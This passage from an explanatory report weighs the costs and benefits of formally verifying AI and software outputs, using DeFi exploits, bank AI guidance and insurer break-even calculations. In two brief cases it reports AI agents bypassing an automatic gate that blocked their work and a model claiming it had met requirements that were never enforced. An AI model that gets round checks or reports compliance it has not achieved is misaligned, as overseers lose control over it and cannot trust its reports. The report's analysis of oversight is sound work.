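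Trail of Bits considers fuzzing the most effective way to check properties like these, with formal verification as a complement. It makes two fuzzers, so it has an interest in that view, but one of them had already found similar rounding problems in Balancer in early 2021. A fuzzer runs the real arithmetic and has to find only one bad case to show that a property fails. Like formal verification, it needs somebody to write down the property first, so a team that has done so can use both methods.

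Rounding attacks became common only after the 2022 review. Trail of Bits lists attacks on Hundred Finance in 2023 and Sonne Finance in 2024, and advises teams to revisit their tests after every new kind of attack. Proofs also need revisiting, because even if a contract's code never changes, its owners can learn that they should have proved a different property.

### Cetus: a faulty overflow check

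Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, lost about $223 million on 22 May 2025 in what BlockSec's *#1 Cetus Incident* (2026) calls the year's largest hack in decentralised finance. Blockworks' *Sui shares details on $220M Cetus exploit, vows to step up security* reports that about $162 million of that was frozen a few days later, so even blockchain losses are sometimes partly reversible.

Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) traces the loss to an overflow check that used the wrong limit. To work out how many tokens a user must deposit for a share of a pool, one function in the contract multiplied a number n by 2⁶⁴ and stored the result in 256 bits, so n had to be below 2¹⁹². The function multiplied by shifting bits. Sui's programming language stops a program when an ordinary multiplication overflows, but not when a bit shift does, so the function had its own check.

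An eight-digit calculator that drops leading digits that don't fit has the same problem. Multiplying 1,000,003 by 100 should give 100,000,300, but the calculator shows 300, as if the first number had been 3. The attacker chose n just above 2¹⁹², so almost nothing remained after the multiplication. The contract then gave the attacker a very large share of the pool for a single unit of a token.

Several audits had missed the fault. In early 2023, the security firm OtterSec found a similar overflow in a version for another blockchain. The developers fixed it, but introduced the new fault when they moved the code to Sui. OtterSec and MoveBit audited the Sui version without finding it, and Zellic reported nothing serious in April 2025. Dedaub thinks the arithmetic library may have been out of scope. Dedaub's account mentions no formal verification of the function.

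The missing property is that any n the check accepts can be multiplied by 2⁶⁴ without losing digits. A solver can decide this easily because n has a fixed length and no other part of the contract matters. According to a post on the developer forum Peera, the first repair was also wrong, so there were three versions of the check.

| Version | Rejects n if | Accepted values that overflow |
|---|---|---|
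| Original | n > 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² | Almost every 256-bit number |
| First repair | n > 2¹⁹² | Only 2¹⁹² itself |
| Second repair | n ≥ 2¹⁹² | None |

Finding the fault in the original version didn't require a solver. Nearly all 256-bit numbers are above 2¹⁹², so a single random 256-bit input would almost certainly have exposed it, if somebody had written a test for the property. The first repair left one bad value, which random tests would almost never find. A solver would find it at once, and so would a tester who tried the boundary. That value may have been harmless in practice, because n was the product of two numbers in the contract, and such a product is exactly 2¹⁹² only if both are powers of two.

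A formal check of Cetus would therefore have been easy and conclusive. Balancer's properties were just as easy to state but much harder to prove, because they concern what happens to a whole pool over several swaps.

### Do verified contracts lose less?

Neither two famous failures nor a comparison of total losses is enough to answer this question. Suppose 100 verified contracts hold $100 million each and 1,000 unverified ones hold $1 million each. Every year, attackers empty 1% of the verified contracts and 5% of the unverified ones. The verified contracts lose $100 million and the unverified ones lose $50 million, even though a dollar in an unverified contract is five times as likely to be stolen.

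Comparing losses per dollar held would fix that problem, but others would remain. Owners who pay for proofs probably also pay for more audits and better programmers, so verified contracts might do better even if the proofs added nothing. Attackers put more effort into contracts that hold more money. Faults that a prover finds before launch never appear in the loss figures. And because a few enormous thefts account for much of the money lost, a single attack can reverse the result for a year.

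The label "verified" or "audited" can also mislead. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) point out that their firm, OpenZeppelin, had audited versions of Balancer's code that predated the flaw. A fair study would have to record which properties had been proved, and for which version, before any attack, and then compare contracts of similar size, age and complexity.

Some losses have causes outside the contract's code. Runtime Verification, another company that sells formal verification, describes how Kelp DAO lost $292 million although its contract worked as designed. The contract released the money because a single outside verifier, which attackers had compromised, had approved the message. A rule requiring at least two verifiers to approve each message would have been easy to encode, but it concerns how operators configure the system, not whether the code is correct.

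Runtime limits can reduce losses from all these causes. Trail of Bits recommends controls such as rate limits, delays and the ability to pause a contract. Certora noticed the Balancer attack half an hour after it began, but the attackers had finished by then, according to Barda and colleagues' timing. If a $100 million pool limited withdrawals to 2% an hour, its owners would lose at most $2 million in the first hour. However, honest users with large deposits would also have to wait to withdraw their money.

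### What US bank regulators ask for

Banks use the term "model risk" for the danger of losing money through a faulty or misused model. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, but regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

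The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also excludes fixed rule-based software that doesn't rely on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a language model proposes a payment and a solver checks it against a list of limits, the guidance may therefore cover neither. It leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for such tools.

For the models it does cover, such as a statistical model that predicts which borrowers will default, the guidance describes three parts of validation. Experts examine the design and assumptions, compare the predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring the model in use. This approach suits forecasts because a solver can't prove that a forecast is right.

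In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. It creates no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may expect stronger controls where an error would do more damage or be harder to reverse. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Suggested controls include narrow permissions, rate limits and automatic shut-offs, and suggested evidence includes attack tests and AI judges.

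Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary or whose models change. This favors firm limits on an agent's actions, which keep working after the provider updates the model. US regulators already seem interested in such limits. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that regulators have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how the bank can shut them down.

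The market-access rule that Knight broke is stricter because it is binding. It requires brokers to have controls designed to stop erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule is about the orders themselves, so it presumably applies equally to those an AI agent creates. A broker can comply with an ordinary runtime check, without a formal proof.

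## How can a team decide for its own pipeline?

Knight Capital's missing limit looks like an obvious purchase now that everyone knows what its absence cost. A team that hasn't had a disaster has to weigh the price of a check against losses it has mostly never seen. It can do so in six steps:

1. List the wrong outputs that would do harm if nobody noticed them, including harm to customers, patients and others outside the company.
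2. For each type, estimate the yearly loss from errors that get past the present checks.
3. Decide which types would violate a property that someone can encode, and work out their share of the loss. This is the encodable share, c.
4. Price the check, including maintenance and false rejections. If a few lines of ordinary code would catch an error type, add that code first and leave those errors out of the calculation.
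5. Try the check on past errors and on a sample of correct outputs.
6. Compare benefit with cost, decide, and set a date for reviewing the decision.

Some harms don't belong in such a calculation. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system may go into use. The method includes prohibitions that no business benefit can outweigh, and it doesn't put prices on non-financial harms in order to add them to financial ones. A hospital might block an AI agent from ever changing a patient's resuscitation instructions, however much time that would save, and use the calculation for everything else. Nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions, but the prohibitions seem sensible, because without them a large enough saving could justify almost anything.

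### The break-even test

On average, the upgrade pays for itself if

**N × p × m × L × c × (1 − r) > K + N × f × H**

The product of the first four factors is the yearly silent loss from the earlier formula, and multiplying by c leaves the part that a formal check could address. The check will still miss some of those encodable errors, for instance because of a mistranslation, and r is the share it misses. On the right, K is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the check, f is the added false rejection rate, and H is the cost of handling one false rejection.

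Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle 1,000,000 claims a year. One percent of the decisions are wrong, the current checks miss 5% of those, and each miss costs $2,000, so silent errors cost $1 million a year. A formal check would cost $300,000 a year to run and miss 2% of the encodable errors. It would also wrongly reject 0.2% of all outputs, at $50 each, which adds $100,000 and brings the check's total cost to $400,000 a year.

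If encodability, c, is 0.6, the benefit is $1,000,000 × 0.6 × 0.98, or $588,000, and the insurer gains $188,000 a year. If c is 0.3 and nothing else changes, the benefit is $294,000 and the insurer loses $106,000 a year, which reverses the decision.

The insurer could get either value of c from the same records:

| Silent error | Number a year | Average cost | Yearly loss | Encodable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
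| Paid for damage that the policy excludes | 100 | $4,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Paid more than several overlapping policies allow | 50 | $4,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Misjudged repair costs from photographs | 300 | $1,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Accepted a fraudulent claim | 50 | $2,000 | $100,000 | No |

The encodable errors make up 30% of all errors but 60% of the total cost, so an insurer that only counted errors would reject a formal check that saves more than it costs.

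It also helps to work out how far each input could move, with the others fixed, before the check stopped paying.

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Encodable share, c | 60% | 41% |
| Miss rate of the present checks, m | 5% | 3.4% |
| Average loss, L | $2,000 | $1,361 |
| Outputs a year, N | 1,000,000 | 615,000 |
| Yearly cost, K | $300,000 | $488,000 |
| Leakage, r | 2% | 33% |
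| Added false rejections, f | 0.2% | 0.58% |

The last two rows show that the check could miss almost a third of the encodable errors and still save money, but would lose money if it wrongly rejected six outputs in 1,000 instead of two. In the test with unreviewed rules, Amazon's checks failed to approve a correct answer in 57% of decisions. At $50 each, failures at that rate would cost this insurer $28.5 million a year. A team that asks a vendor only about missed errors could therefore overlook the largest cost.

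False rejections can also increase leakage. *IACDM* (2026) describes a method for developing software with AI agents. In one trial it reports, an automatic gate blocked four projects whose tests had passed, because the gate couldn't read the test results. The agents bypassed the gate and disclosed that they had. People also bypass gates, and a bypass created for a correct output may later let a wrong one through.

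### Trying the check before buying it

A pilot can estimate c × (1 − r) directly, because this product is the share of past silent losses that the check would have prevented. The insurer needs this share to be above 40%. If the check catches 60 of 100 past errors of similar cost, the true share is probably between 50% and 69%, which is high enough. If it catches 12 of 20, the range is 39% to 78%, which extends below 40%, so the insurer should look for more cases. Whoever writes the rules should see only half of the past errors, so that the other half is a fair test.

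Measuring the false rejection rate requires a larger sample. Among 500 correct outputs, a check with the expected rate of 0.2% would reject about one, and a check at the break-even rate about three, which are too close to tell apart. Among 3,000, they would reject about six and 17.

Past errors can't show how the check will perform on live data, so the pilot should also run in shadow mode, alongside the real process without affecting it. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, describe a shadow-mode run of an AI agent that screened new customers for money laundering at a Vietnamese bank. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A proof about the screening rules would most likely not have caught this error, because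 it would have taken the names as given.

The review date matters because the inputs change at different times. Srivastava proposes giving every piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. For instance, switching to a new language model would invalidate the insurer's figures for p and m, and also for r if a model translates the claims into logic. It would not invalidate a proof about the policy rules. K is worth re-estimating at least once a year because AI is making proofs cheaper. It may fall less than people expect, since Hickey notes that AI has lowered the cost of producing proofs but has not by itself lowered the cost of trusting them.

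### What a better AI judge does to the case

The miss rate m applies to the checks a team already has. If the insurer improves its AI judge, a formal check will prevent fewer silent errors but still cost $400,000.

| Miss rate with the AI judge | Yearly silent loss | Benefit of adding the formal check (c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $588,000 |
| 3.4% | $680,000 | $400,000 |
| 2% | $400,000 | $235,000 |
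| 0.5% | $100,000 | $59,000 |

A better judge can also reduce errors that nobody can encode. Suppose one lowers the miss rate to 2%, costs two cents per claim ($20,000 a year) and adds $100,000 in false rejections. It saves $600,000 and costs $120,000, a net gain of $480,000, compared with $188,000 for the formal check. Buying both gains about $315,000, less than the judge alone. On these figures, the insurer should upgrade the judge and leave the formal check for later.

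The encodable share, c, may also change after the upgrade. In *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, GPT-5.5 found all 612 rule violations, so a strong judge may be best at catching the errors a solver would also catch. If only 10% of the insurer's remaining $400,000 loss were encodable, the formal check would save $39,000. But judges often miss omissions, so c could rise where a rule can require the missing item.

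This comparison depends on the judge's miss rate staying at 2%. A team should test the judge on unusual cases as well as typical ones, because AI performance can collapse when the inputs change. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites a neural network that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those in its training data but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer clues. The network was small and specialised, and current language models are far more capable, but a judge tested on car claims may still do worse on flood claims.

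### Four combinations of cost and encodability

Practitioners who verify software weigh similar factors. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 of them. Twenty-two named the criticality of the software as a key reason to verify it, and 11 said that verification is infeasible or of limited use without well-defined requirements. Ten raised cost-benefit concerns, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Most of the interviewees were researchers and many had built the tools they used, so their doubts are stronger evidence than their enthusiasm. However, AI has since made proofs much cheaper.

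| | Easy to encode | Hard to encode |
|---|---|---|
| **Silent errors are costly** | Use a formal check if it passes the break-even test | Change the task, or keep people in charge |
| **Silent errors are cheap** | Use types, schemas and simple rules | Use an AI judge and inspect a sample |

If the insurer's average silent error cost $20 instead of $2,000, the yearly loss would be $10,000. A check would be worth at most that much a year, even if every error could be encoded and caught. A type check might cost less, but a solver with a maintained set of rules probably wouldn't.

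The top right cell is the difficult one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) divides work by what it costs to automate and to verify. It calls work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". In the paper's economic model, companies automate this work anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. The scheme doesn't separately measure the damage an error does, so it would group a bad film recommendation with a bad diagnosis if both were equally hard to check.

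### Options when errors are costly and hard to encode

A low encodable share doesn't always rule out a formal check. If silent errors cost $50 million a year and only 5% of that is encodable, the benefit is still $2.45 million, about six times the cost in the insurer's example. The team would need other measures for the remaining loss of more than $47 million, but encoding a few necessary conditions can still be well worth the money. Kong and colleagues give the example of drug discovery, where a program can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a neural network estimates whether a molecule is toxic.

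The insurer could narrow what the AI system is allowed to do. It can't encode a correct reading of a photograph, but it can stop the AI from paying more than $1,000 on the basis of photographs alone. This cap doesn't make the readings more accurate, but it limits the loss from a bad one. Srivastava requires such limits to be enforced by a mechanism that doesn't depend on the model's output. *IACDM* shows why with one version of its software, which ran on a platform where most of the enforcement couldn't operate. The model simply reported that it had met each requirement. The developer withdrew that version in May 2026. This is a single case, and the developer only estimated how much of the enforcement was missing.

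A team can also require a certificate. The insurer could ask the AI for a list of parts, each with a price from an approved catalogue, instead of only a total repair cost. A program can then confirm the prices and the sum, but it can't check whether the car needs a new door.

Certificates work best for problems where a solution is hard to find but easy to check, such as staff rosters and delivery routes. Kong and colleagues cite a delivery benchmark on which neural methods produced routes that broke the constraints 38.22% of the time. A newer system that repairs its routes in up to ten rounds reduced this to 0.03%. Kong and colleagues recommend that a conventional solver take over when the AI's answer keeps failing the check, which can cost less than sending rejected answers to a person. A route that passes the check is feasible but may not be the shortest.

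The team can also keep human approval, at least for the riskiest outputs. If each review takes five minutes and costs $5, reviewing all the insurer's claims would cost $5 million a year, while reviewing the riskiest 2% would cost $100,000. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that the actual system's approval logs are needed to tell whether reviewers are checking outputs or approving them by reflex. Reviewers who approve 500 claims in a row at four seconds each are not checking them.

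The last option is not to automate the task. Suppose automation would save $3 million a year in staff time, but even with the best available checks, silent errors would cost $4 million a year more than they do under the current manual process. The company, its customers or both would be better off without automation. If customers bear most of the $4 million, the company's own accounts may not show the net loss.

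### Upgrading part of a pipeline

A team can formally check only some parts of its pipeline. Brugger and colleagues recommend focusing verification on the most critical components, and 13 of their interviewees favoured combining it with methods such as testing or reported doing so.

A partial upgrade can pay even when a full one doesn't. When c is 0.3, the full check loses $106,000 a year. Suppose 70% of the encodable loss comes from business policies, which make up 30% of the claims, and a check for these alone costs $120,000 a year. The benefit is 70% of $294,000, or about $206,000. Including the cost of 30% of the false rejections, the total cost is $150,000, so the insurer gains $56,000 a year.

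Running the checks in the right order can also save money. Kong and colleagues describe pipelines that run quick syntax and type checks first, so that only outputs that pass them reach the slower solver. This reduces computing costs, which are often small, but has little effect on the cost of writing rules or handling false rejections.

### Schemes of assurance levels

Some researchers rank checks in levels, and a team could use these rankings to choose which level to aim for. Two rankings from June 2026 each have five levels.

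| Level | Tuan and Sanyal, for company AI agents | *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated test cases | Content filters and AI judges |
| 2 | Limits on the probability of a violation | Tests on selected inputs |
| 3 | Runtime monitor | Runtime monitor |
| 4 | Proof up to a set number of steps | Rules checked by an SMT solver |
| 5 | Proof without that limit | Machine-checked proof of the smallest, most critical decisions |

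Tuan and Sanyal choose the level based on regulation, the agent's autonomy and the consequences of failure. They suggest starting at level 1 and moving selected safety properties up to levels 2 and 3. This advice is practical, but the criteria omit whether anyone can encode the property. A failure with serious consequences may warrant level 5 even when nobody can write down what to prove. Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that levels 4 and 5 may take too much computation for complex agents.

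The clinical scheme treats the levels as different kinds of evidence, not as substitutes. A hospital with a proved rule layer would still need AI judges, because they can assess content that no rule can express. The scheme leaves each team with the more useful question of which decisions to put in the provable layer. However, the paper presents the scheme as a position and didn't test it as a whole.

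Tuan and Sanyal also propose certifying an agent if it passes 95% of its test cases, sending it for human review if it passes between 80% and 95%, and rejecting it below 80%. They call these thresholds illustrative, and no agent in their pilot reached 95%. Certification is also supposed to require tests that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulations, but their best method covered 48.3% of the requirements on their checklist. A pass rate also counts all failures equally, so an agent that fails 5% of its cases could be harmless or ruinous, depending on which cases it fails. Tuan founded the company whose platform the study evaluates.

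*Grading the Graders* (2026) ranks checks from L0, where a model's only check is its own claim to be right, to L5, a guarantee for any property, which is impossible. Checking a property encoded in a decidable system is L3. More samples or a better threshold can improve an L2 check but can't raise it to L3, because the guarantee depends on what establishes that the verdict is true. This is correct, but a higher level isn't always the better choice, and the insurer gained more from a better judge than from a solver.

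A single level can also hide a weak spot. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* separately rates the evidence about an agent's autonomy, operating conditions, permitted actions and controls, then uses the lowest of the four ratings as the headline, so a proof about permitted actions can't make up for guesswork about the controls. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, use one scale for whether a system works as designed and another for whether it works in real use. Formal proof is the third of four levels on the first scale, and long-term monitoring is the top level on the second. A formally proved dosing rule that no hospital has used would rate well on the first scale but have no evidence for the second.

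### Is a 1% violation rate the right threshold?

Kong and colleagues argue that AI systems for problems with strict constraints should include a symbolic checker or solver when people can specify the constraints, checking a solution takes little computation compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences. These conditions are close to those in the break-even test, and the argument is convincing for rosters and routes.

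They also name a violation rate of 1%, mainly to make their thesis testable. They would accept that they were wrong if a purely neural system stayed below 1% on unfamiliar problems in a preregistered test. The best neural Sudoku solver they discuss still failed on about 10.5% of puzzles. They later use the same threshold to dismiss AI judges, whose false acceptances they consider too frequent. GPT-5.5 already beats that threshold on the 612 clinical violations, where even the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.5%, but this result covers only one benchmark.

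The 1% threshold isn't derived from the cost of a violation, so a team shouldn't adopt it as a limit for deployment. With the insurer's costs and c at 0.6, the formal check pays for itself once silent errors exceed 0.034% of outputs. If each error cost $20, the break-even rate would be 3.4%. A 1% threshold would be right only if the average silent error cost about $68.

### Losses too rare to estimate

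*IACDM* gives a similar inequality, comparing the cost of a method's checks with the expected cost of undetected errors, but calls it illustrative because teams rarely have the necessary data in advance. This problem is worst for disasters that have never happened. For example, the insurer may have no idea how likely a faulty rule is to cost it $100 million.

It can still calculate how likely the disaster would have to be for the check to pay. The check costs $400,000 a year and, with c at 0.6, prevents 58.8% of such losses. It therefore breaks even if the yearly probability is

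$400,000 / ($100,000,000 × 0.588) ≈ 0.68%

or about one in 147. People who couldn't name a probability may be able to say whether one in 147 seems far too high or far too low, perhaps by looking at similar companies.

A clean record is not enough to settle the question. By the rule of three, a team would need about 440 years without such a loss to rule out an annual probability of 0.68%. Ten years of records from 44 similar companies would be enough if their risks were independent, but companies that use the same AI model may share its faults.

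If reasonable estimates range from one in 20 to one in 5,000, the team can't decide from the calculation alone. The calculation can still show which fact to investigate, and may keep the team from spending months refining an estimate of H that makes little difference.

### One ruinous loss

The company in the earlier example has $50 million in reserves and a 1% chance each year of losing $100 million. Its expected loss is the same as the insurer's, so the break-even test gives the same result for both. At c = 0.3, the formal check costs $106,000 a year more than it saves on average, so it fails the test.

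Over 20 years, though, the company has an 18% chance of ruin without the check and a 13% chance with it. Many owners would pay $106,000 a year for that reduction, just as they pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. At c = 0.6, the chance of ruin falls to about 8%, which may still be too high.

For a risk like this, the company should first decide what chance of ruin it will accept and then look for the cheapest way to get below it, which may not be a formal check. If a simple cap stopped payments once the day's total reached $5 million, and staff could find the fault before restarting, the same fault would no longer threaten the company. The cap would also work for errors that nobody had thought to encode. A formal check is more attractive when a single output can do irreversible damage, because a cap on the total can't prevent that.

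### When the word "verified" makes people careless

As in the hospital example, people may stop looking for errors that the formal check doesn't cover. In the insurer's case with c at 0.6, reviewers and the AI judge together miss 5% of the unencodable errors, which costs $400,000 a year. If reviewers check less carefully because the claims are "verified" and the miss rate rises to 7.4%, the extra loss cancels the $188,000 gain.

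This objection is serious because such a small change is enough and would be hard to detect. To have a good chance of noticing a rise from 5% to 7.4%, the insurer would have to plant about 1,600 errors before the launch and another 1,600 afterwards. Approval logs can give an earlier warning, for instance if the average review time falls from five minutes to two.

Better wording should also help. The collision-avoidance software Cook examined was formally verified, but only for aircraft that flew with impossible precision. Six of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed stressed the need to document and publish proofs with their assumptions. On the insurer's screen, "Exclusions and limits checked; repair cost not checked" would be more useful than a green tick, because the reviewer would know where to look.
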